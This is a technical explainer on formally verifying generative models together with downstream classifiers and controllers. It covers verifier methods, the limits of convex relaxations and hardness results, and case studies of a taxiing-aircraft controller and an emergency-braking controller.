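# Which generative models can be formally verified together with a downstream classifier?

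## What does it mean to verify a generator and a classifier as one network?

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods that proves statements about every output a trained network can give on a chosen set of inputs. A proof covers every input in the set, even if there are infinitely many, whereas testing covers only a finite sample. A verifier is a program that searches for such proofs. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which take in pixel values, compute a score for each label, and choose the label with the highest score.

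Nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat, as Albarghouthi notes in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), so verification of image classifiers is limited to narrower properties. The most studied is robustness. Under the standard definition, given by Fijalkow and Gupta in *Verification of Neural Networks* (2019), a classifier f is ε-robust around an image x with label c if f(x′) = c for every image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. The norm ‖·‖ is usually the largest change to any single pixel, so the check covers a small box of images that look almost exactly like x.

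Turning a head a few degrees changes many pixels of the face, some of them by a lot, so the image immediately falls outside that box. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) notes that pixel-norm balls cannot directly model changes in camera viewpoint. Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023) make the same point about pose and occlusion in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks Against LVM-Based Specifications*. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) raise it for lighting and runway skid marks in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, where they verify a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using images from a wing-mounted camera.

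Enlarging the ball does not help, because a radius large enough to include the turned head also includes static and smeared faces. The classifier has no right answer for these images, so the property becomes false for uninteresting reasons. Writing the change as a formula works for some cases, such as rotation. But Yuan, Wang and Su (2023) point out in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks* that pixel values vary non-linearly with the angle even for rotation, and that some changes, such as a different facial expression, have no explicit formula.

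A generative model offers another way to describe the set. It is a network trained on example images to turn a list of numbers, called the latent vector, into a new image of the same kind. Small changes to the latent vector tend to change the image in the ways the examples differ. A region of latent vectors can therefore represent a set of realistic images that nobody could define pixel by pixel.

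### The composed query

Let g be the generator, f the classifier, Z a region of latent vectors and Y the set of permitted outputs. The composed query asks for a proof that

f(g(z)) ∈ Y for every z in Z.

Fijalkow and Gupta build the composed network by connecting the output of g to the input of f. For a single-pass generator, the result is an ordinary feed-forward network, and a verifier that supports the layers of both parts can handle it like any other. For a classifier, Y is usually the set of score vectors in which the right label scores highest, defined by a few linear inequalities. For a controller, Y may be a range of steering angles.

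The choice of Z determines what the statement means. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2020), in *Robustness Certification of Generative Models*, wanted to show that an attribute detector, such as one for baldness, gives the same answer whichever way a head is facing. They encoded a photograph and its mirror image as two latent vectors and took Z to be the straight segment between them, whose points decode to the head at intermediate angles. Katz and colleagues used a box instead. Their controller takes an 8 × 16 greyscale image, or 128 numbers, but the composed network takes only four: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error, and two latent variables for details such as how much of the centreline is visible. To follow the aircraft over time, their method divides the input space into cells. Ten slices per variable would give 100 cells for the two state variables, compared with 10¹²⁸ for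 the 128 pixels.

One could also prove the property in two parts. Mirman and colleagues note that it suffices to find a set of images A such that g maps all of Z into A and f maps all of A into Y. However, A may be too large to be useful. If A is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, it must include the pixel-by-pixel average of a left-facing and a right-facing head, which is a picture of neither. A verifier of the composed network can track how each pixel depends on z, and so retain part of the information that is lost by using such a set.

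### What the proof covers

A proof of the composed query covers only the images that g can produce from Z. It does not cover a plausible photograph that g cannot reproduce, even if the photograph differs from a generated image by one grey level. Katz and colleagues measure this gap by computing the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can make, and they use the distribution of these distances to compare generators. Short distances are encouraging, but the proof still does not cover images that the generator cannot produce.

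A generator can also fail in the opposite way, by producing unrealistic images. Fijalkow and Gupta showed 100 generated digits to five people, who correctly identified 96 of them; the other four were unrecognizable or misread. If Z includes points that generate unrealistic images, the query may fail on an image that no camera would take, so it is worth looking at a counterexample before blaming the classifier.

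The verdict depends on the data used to train the generator. Fijalkow and Gupta trained two generators on disjoint halves of a large digit collection, and each classifier they tried scored about the same on images from both. However, their eight classifiers all scored above 99% on the usual test images but between 92.8% and 97.7% on images from a generator whose training digits included rotated, sheared and shifted copies. These are sampled accuracies rather than proofs, but a proof would depend on the training data in the same way.

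### How a verifier reaches an answer

A sound verifier never proves a false property, and a complete one also settles every query if it has enough time. Yuan and colleagues observe that the tools in common use are sound but that most are not complete, because completeness takes a lot of computation. Completeness also requires an exact description of the input set. The composed query meets this requirement because its input set Z is a segment or a box, which a verifier can represent exactly, however complicated the set of images generated from it.

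Most of the difficulty comes from the activation functions between layers. The most common is the ReLU, max(0, x), which passes positive values through (the unit is "on") and replaces negative values with zero (the unit is "off"). A network of ReLUs and linear layers is piecewise affine, meaning it is made of finitely many pieces, each a linear function plus a constant. A unit that is on for some inputs in the region and off for others is called unstable, and a verifier must either approximate it or consider both cases.

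A toy example shows how the main methods differ. Let the latent input be a single number z between −1 and 1. The generator outputs two pixels, x₁ = max(0, z) and x₂ = max(0, −z), and the classifier's score is s = x₁ + x₂. At most one pixel is nonzero for any z, and neither pixel exceeds 1, so s never exceeds 1. Suppose we want to prove that s ≤ 1.2.

Interval arithmetic computes lower and upper bounds for each unit from the bounds of the previous layer. Each pixel lies in [0, 1], so the method bounds s by [0, 2] and cannot prove the property. These bounds include an image with both pixels fully lit, which the generator cannot make. The method is very fast but, according to Mirman and colleagues, often fails to prove properties that hold.

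A zonotope is a set in which every value is a centre plus multiples of shared error terms, each ranging over [−1, 1]. Values that share a term vary together. In the example, x₁ becomes z/2 + 1/4 ± 1/4 and x₂ becomes −z/2 + 1/4 ± 1/4, where each ±1/4 covers the bend in one ReLU. When x₁ and x₂ are added, the z/2 terms cancel, so s lies in [0, 1], which is enough for the proof.

CROWN and its successors use linear bounds, which enclose each unstable ReLU between two straight lines and carry these back to the input. Here x₁ ≤ (z + 1)/2 and x₂ ≤ (1 − z)/2, and adding these gives s ≤ 1. α-CROWN, a refinement, adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the result. Intervals, zonotopes and linear bounds are all relaxations, which means that each encloses the true set in a simpler one, and the slack can build up from layer to layer.

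Exact methods keep the ReLU as it is. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers treat the network as a logical formula over real numbers and look for an assignment that violates the property. Mixed-integer programming gives each unstable unit a variable that is 0 when the unit is off and 1 when it is on, and optimises over all combinations. Albarghouthi calls this family constraint-based, or complete, verification. Its weakness is that the maximum number of on/off patterns doubles with each unstable unit, from 1,024 for ten units to about 10³⁰ for a hundred.

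Branch and bound is a middle option between the two. The verifier tries a fast relaxation first and, if that fails, splits the query and tries again on each part. Splitting the example at z = 0 leaves one pixel dark in each half, and the verifier can then prove s ≤ 1 in both halves with plain intervals. It can split the input region, which works well for a short latent vector, or split unstable units into their on and off cases, which works well for larger ReLU networks.

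*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on thirteen tools that the organisers ran on hardware of equal cost. The best performers used linear bound propagation on graphics processors inside a branch-and-bound search, and α,β-CROWN came first.

The verifier can prove the property, refute it with a counterexample, or leave it undecided because its bounds were too loose or it ran out of time. In the toy example, interval bounds alone leave s ≤ 1.2 undecided, and z = 1 is a counterexample to s ≤ 0.9. For a composed network, the counterexample is a latent vector, which the generator turns into an image that a person can inspect.

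Refutations are easier to trust than proofs because anyone can run the network on the counterexample, as the competition does. It awards 10 points for a correct proof or refutation and nothing for an undecided query, and deducts 150 for a wrong answer. The penalty is meant to discourage unsound answers like those of one entrant, SobolBox. It samples and optimises over inputs, then reports a property as proved if it has found no violation. Its own description calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound". Even sound methods can disagree with the deployed network very close to a decision boundary, because many of the algorithms assume exact real arithmetic while the network rounds its numbers.

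### Four generators as functions

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is trained as a contest between a generator, which produces images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. The composed network usually includes only the generator, which maps a latent vector, typically of a few to a few hundred numbers, to an image in a single pass. A conditional GAN also takes inputs that set the content, such as the aircraft's position in the taxiing example. The only random step is sampling the latent vector, which the composed query replaces with "every z in Z".

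A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of an encoder, which maps an image to a mean and a spread in latent space, and a decoder, which maps a latent vector back to an image. The decoder serves as g. For verification, it has much the same form as a GAN's generator, because it turns a short vector into an image in one pass. The randomness comes from drawing the latent vector from the distribution that the encoder outputs. The encoder also helps in choosing Z, since it gives the latent position of a particular photograph.

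A normalizing flow is a chain of invertible transformations. Since no step may lose information, the latent vector z has as many entries as the image, which means 784 for a 28 × 28 greyscale digit and 12,288 for a 64 × 64 colour picture. The flow turns z into an image in one pass, with no other randomness, and running the chain backwards recovers the z of any image. It also gives an exact probability density for each image, so one can state a query over a density level set, meaning all images whose density exceeds some threshold.

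A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. At each step, its network takes the noisy image and the current noise level and estimates what to remove. Generation takes from a few steps to about a thousand. The starting noise has as many dimensions as the image, or as a compressed version of it in models that use a separate decoder to produce the full-size image. With T denoising steps, a verifier must analyze T copies of the network in sequence, followed by the classifier. Many samplers also add fresh noise between steps, so a query must either treat each draw as a further input or give a probabilistic guarantee. In deterministic samplers, the starting noise is the only random draw.

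### What counts as tractable

Whether a generator is tractable to verify together with a classifier depends on how long the verifier takes to answer a single query on stated hardware and what share of queries it decides, by proof or by counterexample, within a stated time limit.

A quick method can be nearly enough for one composed network and of little use for another. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant in the 2026 competition, searches for a counterexample and computes linear bounds, but does no branching. It decided 15 of the 60 queries in LinearizeNN, which concern the taxiing generator and controller of Katz and colleagues, while nine other tools decided all 60. On 72 queries about a digit classifier that takes its input from a generator that shears the digits, SuperSimple decided 61 and the best tools decided all 72.

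The share of queries a tool decides also needs to be split into proofs and counterexamples. In the competition's cGAN benchmark, a conditional GAN draws a vehicle at a requested distance and a second network estimates that distance from the image. The two best tools decided 20 of the 21 queries, with 8 proofs and 12 counterexamples. Another tool, NNV, decided 11, all by counterexample, so it did not prove the network correct on any query. The benchmark also confines the inputs to small ranges, and shrinking Z generally makes a proof easier. The 20 of 21 result therefore applies to this generator over regions of that size, and the share could be lower over a wider range of distances or scenes.

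## Why do some generators make the joint proof slow or its bounds loose?

A verifier can fail on a composed query in two ways. Its bounds may be too loose to prove a true property, or it may tighten them by splitting the query into cases and run out of time before it has checked every case. The two-pixel generator used above is small enough to show both failures by hand. It takes one number z between −1 and 1 and outputs

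g(z) = (x₁, x₂) = (max(0, z), max(0, −z)).

As z rises from −1 to 1, the image moves from (0, 1) down one axis to the dark image (0, 0), then out along the other axis to (1, 0).

### Lost dependencies between pixels

Box bounds on this generator allow the two pixels to add up to 2, because they don't account for one pixel being dark whenever the other is lit. Carrying linear bounds through both networks, or splitting z at 0, lowers the bound on the sum to its true maximum of 1. Suppose the second network computes the score f = 1.5 − x₁ − x₂ and the verifier must prove that f is positive. Box bounds give a lower bound of −0.5, so the proof fails, while the other two methods give the true minimum of 0.5.

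The box's lower bound is too low by exactly 1 here, but a proof can still succeed with a bound this loose. For f = 2.1 − x₁ − x₂, the same box gives a lower bound of 0.1, which is enough. The larger the margin by which the property holds, the looser the bound can be.

Real generators create many more dependencies than this one. In the taxiing example of Katz and colleagues, 128 pixels depend on four numbers. A box around the generated images has 2¹²⁸ corners, and nearly all of them look like random noise. A verifier can lose track of dependencies in the same way wherever it boxes an intermediate result, so the loss can build up when a system applies a network repeatedly, as a diffusion model does. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) addresses this problem in controllers that steer a vehicle or aircraft over many time steps. Its verifier boxes the state after each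 step by default, and carries linear bounds across steps only where the boxes are too loose.

### Image sets that are not convex

Linear bounds are not always enough to complete the proof. Suppose the score is now f = 0.4 − min(x₁, x₂), which a ReLU network can compute because min(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − max(0, x₁ − x₂). One of the two pixels is always zero, so f equals 0.4 on every generated image.

The generated images form two line segments that meet at a right angle. Any convex set that contains both segments also contains (0.5, 0.5), the midpoint of (1, 0) and (0, 1). The generator cannot produce that image, and f is −0.1 there. Any method that encloses the images in a single convex set therefore gives a lower bound of −0.1 or less, so the proof fails.

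Linear bound propagation reaches exactly this limit. It replaces max(0, x₁ − x₂) with a lower bound α(x₁ − x₂), where any slope α between 0 and 1 is valid. With α = ½, the score is at least 0.4 − (x₁ + x₂)/2, which is at least −0.1 because the linear bound on the sum of the pixels is 1. No other slope gives a higher bound. The error can also be arbitrarily large. For example, the score 0.4 − 100·min(x₁, x₂) is still 0.4 on every generated image, but −49.6 at (0.5, 0.5).

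The first score did not have this problem because it was affine. An affine function on a convex set takes its minimum at a corner, and the corners of the smallest convex set containing the images are generated images. A classifier with hidden layers is not affine, so it may take its worst value at a blend of images that the generator never outputs.

*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) proves a general limit on relaxations that treat one layer at a time. If a ReLU network is split at any hidden layer into a first part g and a second part f, such a relaxation can never give a better lower bound than the minimum of f over the convex hull of g's outputs (the smallest convex set that contains them). This holds even if the relaxation handles all the neurons in a layer jointly and optimally. Relaxations that span several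 layers can avoid this limit in particular cases. But for any fixed fraction of the network's depth less than the whole, Mao and colleagues construct a network on which a relaxation spanning that fraction has an arbitrarily large error. Similar limits apply to networks with sigmoid and tanh activations.

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) points out that a relaxation of the entire network at once would be exact, but finding it is no easier than solving the original problem. Using more computing power on the usual relaxations, which treat each neuron separately, also helps little. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the best such relaxation exactly for classifiers of digits and small photographs, but this closed little of the gap between what fast verifiers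 could prove and what attacks could refute.

Rewriting the network as a different one that computes the same function doesn't help these per-neuron relaxations either. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller et al., 2023) shows that for some very simple functions of two or more inputs, such as the maximum of two numbers, the relaxations cannot give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the function. Mao and colleagues prove that a suitable rewriting always exists for relaxations that treat a whole layer jointly, but their construction uses the network's exact output range, which is what the verifier was trying to find.

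Splitting the range of z solves the problem. For z between 0 and 1, the images form a single segment, every ReLU in both networks stays on or stays off, and the composed network reduces to the constant 0.4. The other half works the same way. Splitting also works away from the bend. If the verifier splits z at 0.2, the left part still contains the corner at (0, 0), but its convex hull reaches only to (1/6, 1/6) along the diagonal, where f is about 0.23. This bound is loose but still proves the property. Mao and colleagues show that to get exact bounds from the best layer-by-layer relaxation, each part must have a convex image at every layer. If the property holds with some margin, the verifier can stop splitting earlier. When Z is a line segment, a verifier can also avoid the problem by following the exact chain of pieces into which the network bends it.

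### Unstable neurons

Splitting unstable units into on and off cases tightens the bounds but can create up to 2ᵏ on/off patterns for k units. Each pattern is easy to check because, as *Learning to Split* (2025) explains, a ReLU network is a single affine function once the state of every unit is fixed. Each unit the verifier proves stable halves this maximum.

Unstable units are also where a ReLU network's bounds become loose. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes the usual relaxation for a unit whose input ranges from l < 0 to u > 0. It bounds the output from above by the line from (l, 0) to (u, u), and from below by a line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. The gap between the upper line and the true function is largest at zero, where it equals |l|u/(|l| + u). This gap is 0.5 for an input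 range of [−1, 1] and 5 for a range of [−10, 10].

This slack widens the ranges that the verifier computes for the next layer, so some stable units there appear to cross zero. Each unit that appears to cross zero adds slack of its own. After many layers, the computed ranges can be far wider than the true ones, even if every step was reasonably tight.

A generator also makes the classifier behind it harder to verify. In an ordinary robustness query, each pixel changes by perhaps one grey level, and most of the classifier's units stay either on or off. Along a latent segment that turns a head, a pixel can go from background to skin to hair, so many more of the classifier's units switch on or off. The verifier must handle these in addition to the generator's unstable units. Shrinking Z reduces the number of unstable units in both networks.

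### Latent dimension

A verifier can split the latent region into cells. Dividing each of d latent variables into m parts gives mᵈ cells, which is manageable for the four inputs of the taxiing network but not for a hundred latent variables. Branch and bound does better than a uniform grid because it splits only the cells it has not yet proved, but the number of cells can still grow exponentially with d. For this reason, *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) calls input splitting intractable for image classification. Composing the classifier with a generator that has a short latent vector avoids this problem, because the verifier splits a few latent variables instead of the pixels.

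Splitting the input into smaller regions lets the verifier easily recompute tighter ranges at every layer, as Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*. When the verifier instead splits on a ReLU in the middle of the network, the layers before that ReLU may keep their old ranges. Their two input-splitting algorithms were highly effective, but only on small problems with few inputs. Input splitting also works with any activation function, as *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) notes.

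When the latent vector is long, it is more practical to split on unstable neurons than on the latent inputs. Each split fixes a ReLU as on or off, which makes it linear and removes the slack in its bounds. The number of cases depends on how many neurons need splitting, not on the length of the latent vector. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) describes this as far more efficient than input splitting when the input has many dimensions.

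A neuron split needs an extra step to be effective. Assuming that a unit is on also restricts z to the part of the region where the unit's input is positive, but plain linear bound propagation ignores this restriction because it bounds each neuron independently. Akinwande and colleagues explain that β-CROWN adds the restriction to the bound with a Lagrange multiplier, a non-negative weight that it tunes together with the slopes of the relaxation. In the two-pixel example, the two kinds of split are the same because the first ReLU is on exactly when z is positive.

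A short latent vector also limits how many on/off patterns can occur. With the min score, the composed example has three ReLUs, whose inputs are z, −z and x₁ − x₂. All three are unstable, so there are eight conceivable patterns, but only two occur at more than a single value of z, one for positive z and one for negative z.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper limit on the order of nʰᵈ linear pieces for a ReLU network with d inputs and h hidden layers of at most n units each. A network with five hidden layers of 100 units has 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁵⁰, conceivable on/off patterns if every unit is unstable. The limit on linear pieces is on the order of 10¹⁰ with one latent variable and 10²⁰ with two, but with twenty it is 10²⁰⁰, which exceeds the number of patterns and is no longer useful. So a low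 latent dimension can help even a verifier that splits on neurons, because most combinations of its splits then contain no latent vector, and good bounds can rule many of them out early.

### Sigmoids, exponentials and products

Many generators are not piecewise affine. GAN generators and VAE decoders often end in a tanh or a sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), to keep pixel values in range. Many normalizing flows multiply some entries of a vector by the exponential of a function of the others. Diffusion models often contain attention layers, which multiply computed values by each other and apply a softmax, a ratio of exponentials.

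A verifier can still enclose such functions between straight lines. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) explains how to do this for a sigmoid. For positive inputs the curve bends downwards, so the chord between the endpoints of the range is the tightest lower bound and a tangent serves as the upper bound. For negative inputs the curve bends upwards, so the chord is the tightest upper bound and a tangent serves as the lower bound. If the range includes zero, the curve can bend both ways, and the verifier must choose the lines more carefully.

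Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, replace such case-by-case rules with a general one. Pick any slope m, and shift the line mx upwards by

b(m) = max (a(x) − mx), taken over all x in the unit's input range,

where a is the activation function. The shifted line lies above a for every choice of m, so the verifier can tune the slopes without having to check soundness again. For sigmoid and tanh the maximum has a closed formula. Where there is none, the method computes a piecewise-linear envelope of the function once and uses that instead. Kern and colleagues report up to 7.8 times as many verified properties as with earlier methods, and their code for a shared set of activation functions takes 154 lines where α-CROWN needs 1,340.

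Products lose tightness in a different way, because their best linear bounds depend on the ranges of both factors. Suppose f = 0.2 − x₁x₂ in the running example. The product is zero on every generated image, so f is always 0.2. For two factors between 0 and 1, the standard upper bounds on the product are x₁ and x₂ themselves. The best combination of the two gives x₁x₂ ≤ 0.5 and hence f ≥ −0.3. Convexity alone lowers the bound from 0.2 to −0.05, the value of f at (0.5, 0.5), and relaxing the product lowers it further to −0.3. Splitting z at 0 again removes all the error, since one factor is then zero in each half.

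Splitting is less effective on smooth functions than on ReLUs. Splitting a ReLU at zero makes each piece linear, which no split can do for a sigmoid. Halving the input range cuts the gap between a smooth curve and its chord to roughly a quarter, so the bounds tighten quickly but never become exact. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* therefore treats activation splitting as complete for piecewise-linear units but not for sigmoid or tanh. A proof can still succeed without exact bounds, since it needs only enough splits to bring the remaining slack below the margin.

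The main tool for this is GenBaB, which Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) presented in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* and which is now part of α,β-CROWN. It can split the input of any nonlinear operation, including either factor of a product. Since zero is no longer the obvious place to split, GenBaB builds a table of good splitting points in advance. For each possible input range, it looks for the point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower bounding lines on the two sides. Building the table took between 49 seconds and about 13 minutes per model. During the search, GenBaB uses linear bounds saved from the first pass to estimate which split would help most.

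Shi and colleagues tested it on classifiers of small colour photographs. Each pixel could change by 1/255, and each image had a 300-second time limit. They kept only hard images, on which plain CROWN had failed and an attack had found no counterexample. The table gives the number proved out of 100 for four-layer networks.

| Activation | Units per layer | Without splitting | With GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|
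| Sigmoid | 100 | 28 | 58 |
| Sigmoid | 500 | 16 | 24 |
| Sine | 100 | 4 | 60 |
| Sine | 500 | 4 | 22 |
| GELU | 100 | 44 | 82 |
| GELU | 500 | 27 | 39 |

GELU is a smooth activation function similar to ReLU. Splitting helps in every row, but much less in the wider networks. These networks are classifiers verified over tiny pixel boxes, so the counts do not apply to generators. Splitting probably also helps less in wider generators, because the verifier has more units to split in the same time.

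The gains looked even larger on small vision transformers, which contain attention layers. For one model, splitting only the ReLUs raised the number of images proved from 3 to 70, out of 92 that might have been provable, and the treatment of products and exponentials added just two more. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) still describes tight and scalable verification as substantially more complex for attention than for ReLUs.

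The more recent CLIPPER algorithm of Akinwande and colleagues applies the same approach to whole systems, verifying a neural controller together with the nonlinear equations of the vehicle it steers. It can split the controller's neurons, the starting state, or the state at any later time step. CLIPPER solved ten of twelve standard benchmark problems and the next best tool solved eight, while two earlier solvers based on mixed-integer programming could accept only four. On two of the problems, with the number of cases held at 96, allowing splits on later states made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume than splitting the starting state alone. The generated image is a similar intermediate state in a composed network, but it has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, while the vehicle states had at most twelve.

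It is also unknown whether any algorithm can exactly settle every query about networks with smooth activations such as sigmoid or tanh. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) proves that this question is equivalent to one Tarski posed about arithmetic with the exponential function, which had been open since the 1950s. If a small error tolerance is allowed, the problem becomes decidable and is NP-complete, as it is for ReLU networks. *Verisig* (2018) had already shown that an exact procedure exists for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer, under mild assumptions. A verifier may therefore leave queries undecided for a generator that ends in sigmoids when the score is extremely close to the threshold, but a clear margin avoids the problem.

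### What the NP-hardness result leaves open

Finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is NP-complete. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size.

Verifying a ReLU network can be as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution. Take a formula made of clauses such as "a or b or c", and give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable. For each input x, add the term min(x, 1 − x), which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. For each clause, add a term such as max(0, 1 − a − b − c), which, when the inputs are all 0 or 1, is zero only if at least one of a, b and c is 1. The negation of a is written as 1 − a. One hidden layer of ReLUs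 can compute the sum of these terms, which is never negative and can reach zero exactly when some assignment makes the whole formula true. Proving that the output is always positive therefore proves that the formula has no solution, and no known method does this quickly for every formula.

Froese and colleagues study how hard verification is when the number of inputs or layers is small. If both are fixed, an algorithm can list and check all the network's linear pieces in polynomial time, but the exponent grows with the product of the two numbers. If Boolean satisfiability takes exponential time, as is commonly assumed, no algorithm does fundamentally better in the worst case. If the number of layers can grow without limit, the problem is NP-hard even with a single input. A deep generator can therefore be hard to verify even when its latent region has only one dimension.

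The hardness result covers ReLU-based GAN generators, VAE decoders and flows alike, so it gives no reason to prefer one. Its hard instances encode logic problems, with weights chosen to make every unit's on/off state matter, whereas many units in a trained network may be stable over a modest latent region. The taxiing queries that nine competition tools decided in full belong to the same NP-hard class. Experiments on particular generators are needed to find out how much wider the region or how much deeper the generator could become before those tools ran out of time.

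## How far has joint verification got with generative adversarial networks?

A verifier has relatively little of a GAN to analyse, only a single pass through the generator, because the proof doesn't include an encoder or discriminator. The discriminator can therefore be as large and complicated as training requires without making the query harder. The designer also chooses the length of the latent vector before training and can keep it to two or four variables, few enough for a verifier to split.

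### The taxiing aircraft

Most later work builds on the taxiing study by Katz and colleagues, released as a preprint in 2021 and published in a journal in 2022. The aircraft is a Cessna 208B moving at 5 metres per second. The training data are 10,000 flight-simulator images covering 200 metres of one runway, with the aircraft up to 11 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course.

Katz and colleagues first trained a deep convolutional GAN, a standard design for images. Most verifiers accepted only fully connected networks with piecewise-linear activations, so the team then trained a simpler generator, with four hidden layers of 256 ReLUs each, to imitate the convolutional one. Its training minimised the pixel-by-pixel difference between the two generators' outputs, with a small extra term for the discriminator's score. The proof covers only the simpler generator's images.

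The controller's network estimates the aircraft's sideways position p and heading error θ from the 8 × 16 image. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. The version of the composed network that Ladner and colleagues list for the LinearizeNN benchmark has about 203,000 parameters.

To verify the system over time, Katz and colleagues divided each of the two state variables into 128 intervals, giving 16,384 cells. For each cell, they computed the smallest and largest steering angle over all states in the cell and all latent vectors with both variables between −0.8 and 0.8. They used a modified version of DeepZ, a zonotope method, inside a branch-and-bound search that splits the inputs until the optimum is known to within 10⁻⁴. The latent variables ranged from −1 to 1 in training, but the proof covers a narrower range because images near the ends often had artefacts.

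The equations of motion turn each cell's steering range into a rectangle of possible next states. Every cell that overlaps the rectangle counts as a possible successor, which gives a graph of cells to search. A cell is safe if no chain of successors from it leads off the runway. The rectangles are larger than the true sets of next states, so a chain that leads off the runway does not prove that the aircraft would crash, and the cell remains undecided.

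The search proved that an aircraft starting anywhere across the runway's width stays on the runway, provided its heading error is reasonably small. In the undecided cells on the runway, the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards, and probably has no time to turn. Katz and colleagues also proved that an aircraft starting within 10 metres of the centreline and 10 degrees of straight ahead reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. They do not report a run time.

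### Error within a step and error between steps

The composed network in this study was small, but the method still lost a lot of precision around it. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2025) trace the loss to two sources.

One-step error arises within a single control period. The older method bounds the steering angle separately and then combines its extremes with those of the state, ignoring how the angle depends on the state. Suppose that a heading error x lies between 0 and 1 and the controller corrects it by −x/2. The next error is x/2, which lies between 0 and 0.5. But the older method uses only the range of the correction, −0.5 to 0, so it bounds the next error between −0.5 and 1. That range is three times as wide as the true one and doesn't show that the controller reduces the error.

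Multi-step error comes from rounding to cells. After each step, the method replaces the set of reachable states with every cell the set touches, however small the overlap, and starts the next step from those entire cells.

Cai and colleagues reduce one-step error by composing the equations of motion with the generator and controller, so that the verifier bounds the next state directly. The simplest way to do this is to add the equations as a final layer, but this failed for the taxiing aircraft, whose equations include a tangent. In the first round, α,β-CROWN's bounds on the steering angle were so loose that they included 90 degrees, where the tangent is infinite.

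They instead used nnenum, an exact verifier for ReLU networks that returns the output set as a union of star sets. Each star set records how the outputs depend on the inputs. A linear approximation of the equations, plus a bound on its error, then maps each star set to the next state. This keeps the dependence between state and steering but works only for ReLU networks of moderate size.

The control loop is unrolled to reduce multi-step error. The verifier receives two or three consecutive copies of the generator, controller and equations of motion, treats them as one network, and rounds to cells only after the last copy. Each copy needs its own latent variables because the surroundings may change between steps, so the taxiing system has six inputs for two steps, compared with four for one.

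Starting from a single cell, the older method reached 55 cells after two steps. Composition alone reduced this to 40, and adding two-step unrolling reduced it to 25. Over a full run from the same starting region as in the original study, the reachable set settled at 661 cells with the older method, 383 with composition alone and 240 with two-step unrolling added. The older method's final set was 175% larger than the two-step method's.

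All three methods proved that the aircraft converges to the centre, so the extra precision did not change that result. It mattered in two harder variants, described in an appendix to the preprint *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024). When the cells were twice as wide and twice as high, only the two-step method could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. With a less thoroughly trained controller, only the two new methods succeeded.

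### Emergency braking with larger networks

The second system that Cai and colleagues study is a car that must stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. Its state consists of the distance to that vehicle, up to 60 metres, and the car's speed, up to 30 metres per second. They divide each range into 100 slices, giving 10,000 cells. A conditional GAN generates an image of the view ahead from the distance and four latent variables. The controller estimates the distance from this image, then uses this estimate and the speed to set the braking force.

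The combined network of generator and controller has two versions. The convolutional version produces 32 × 32 greyscale images (1,024 numbers each) and has eight convolutional layers across generator and controller. The transformer version produces colour images of the same size (3,072 numbers each, 24 times as many as in the taxiing study) and has 22 convolutional layers and two self-attention layers. Neither version could be analysed exactly, because of their size and their use of functions other than ReLU. The braking equations are linear, so α,β-CROWN could handle them as an extra layer.

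The table shows how many of the 10,000 cells each method proved safe. "Unsafe" cells are those where simulation found a collision, and the last column counts the cells that neither simulation nor the three-step method settled.

| Version and control rate | Unsafe | 1-step | 2-step | 3-step | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 20 per second | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| Convolutional, 10 per second | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
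| Convolutional, 5 per second | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |
| Transformer, 10 per second | 3,517 | 390 | 2,890 | 5,707 | 776 |

These figures follow the main text; the preprint's appendix has the labels for 5 and 20 decisions per second the wrong way round.

The zero in the first row is due to rounding. A car 60 metres away and moving at no more than 0.3 metres per second travels at most 1.5 centimetres in one period of 0.05 seconds, while a cell is 60 centimetres wide. A car at the near edge of its cell still crosses into the next one, so the method marks that whole cell as reachable. This error repeats at each step, and within about a hundred steps, or five seconds, the method treats the car as able to have covered the full 60 metres. The two-step method proves the car's starting cell safe.

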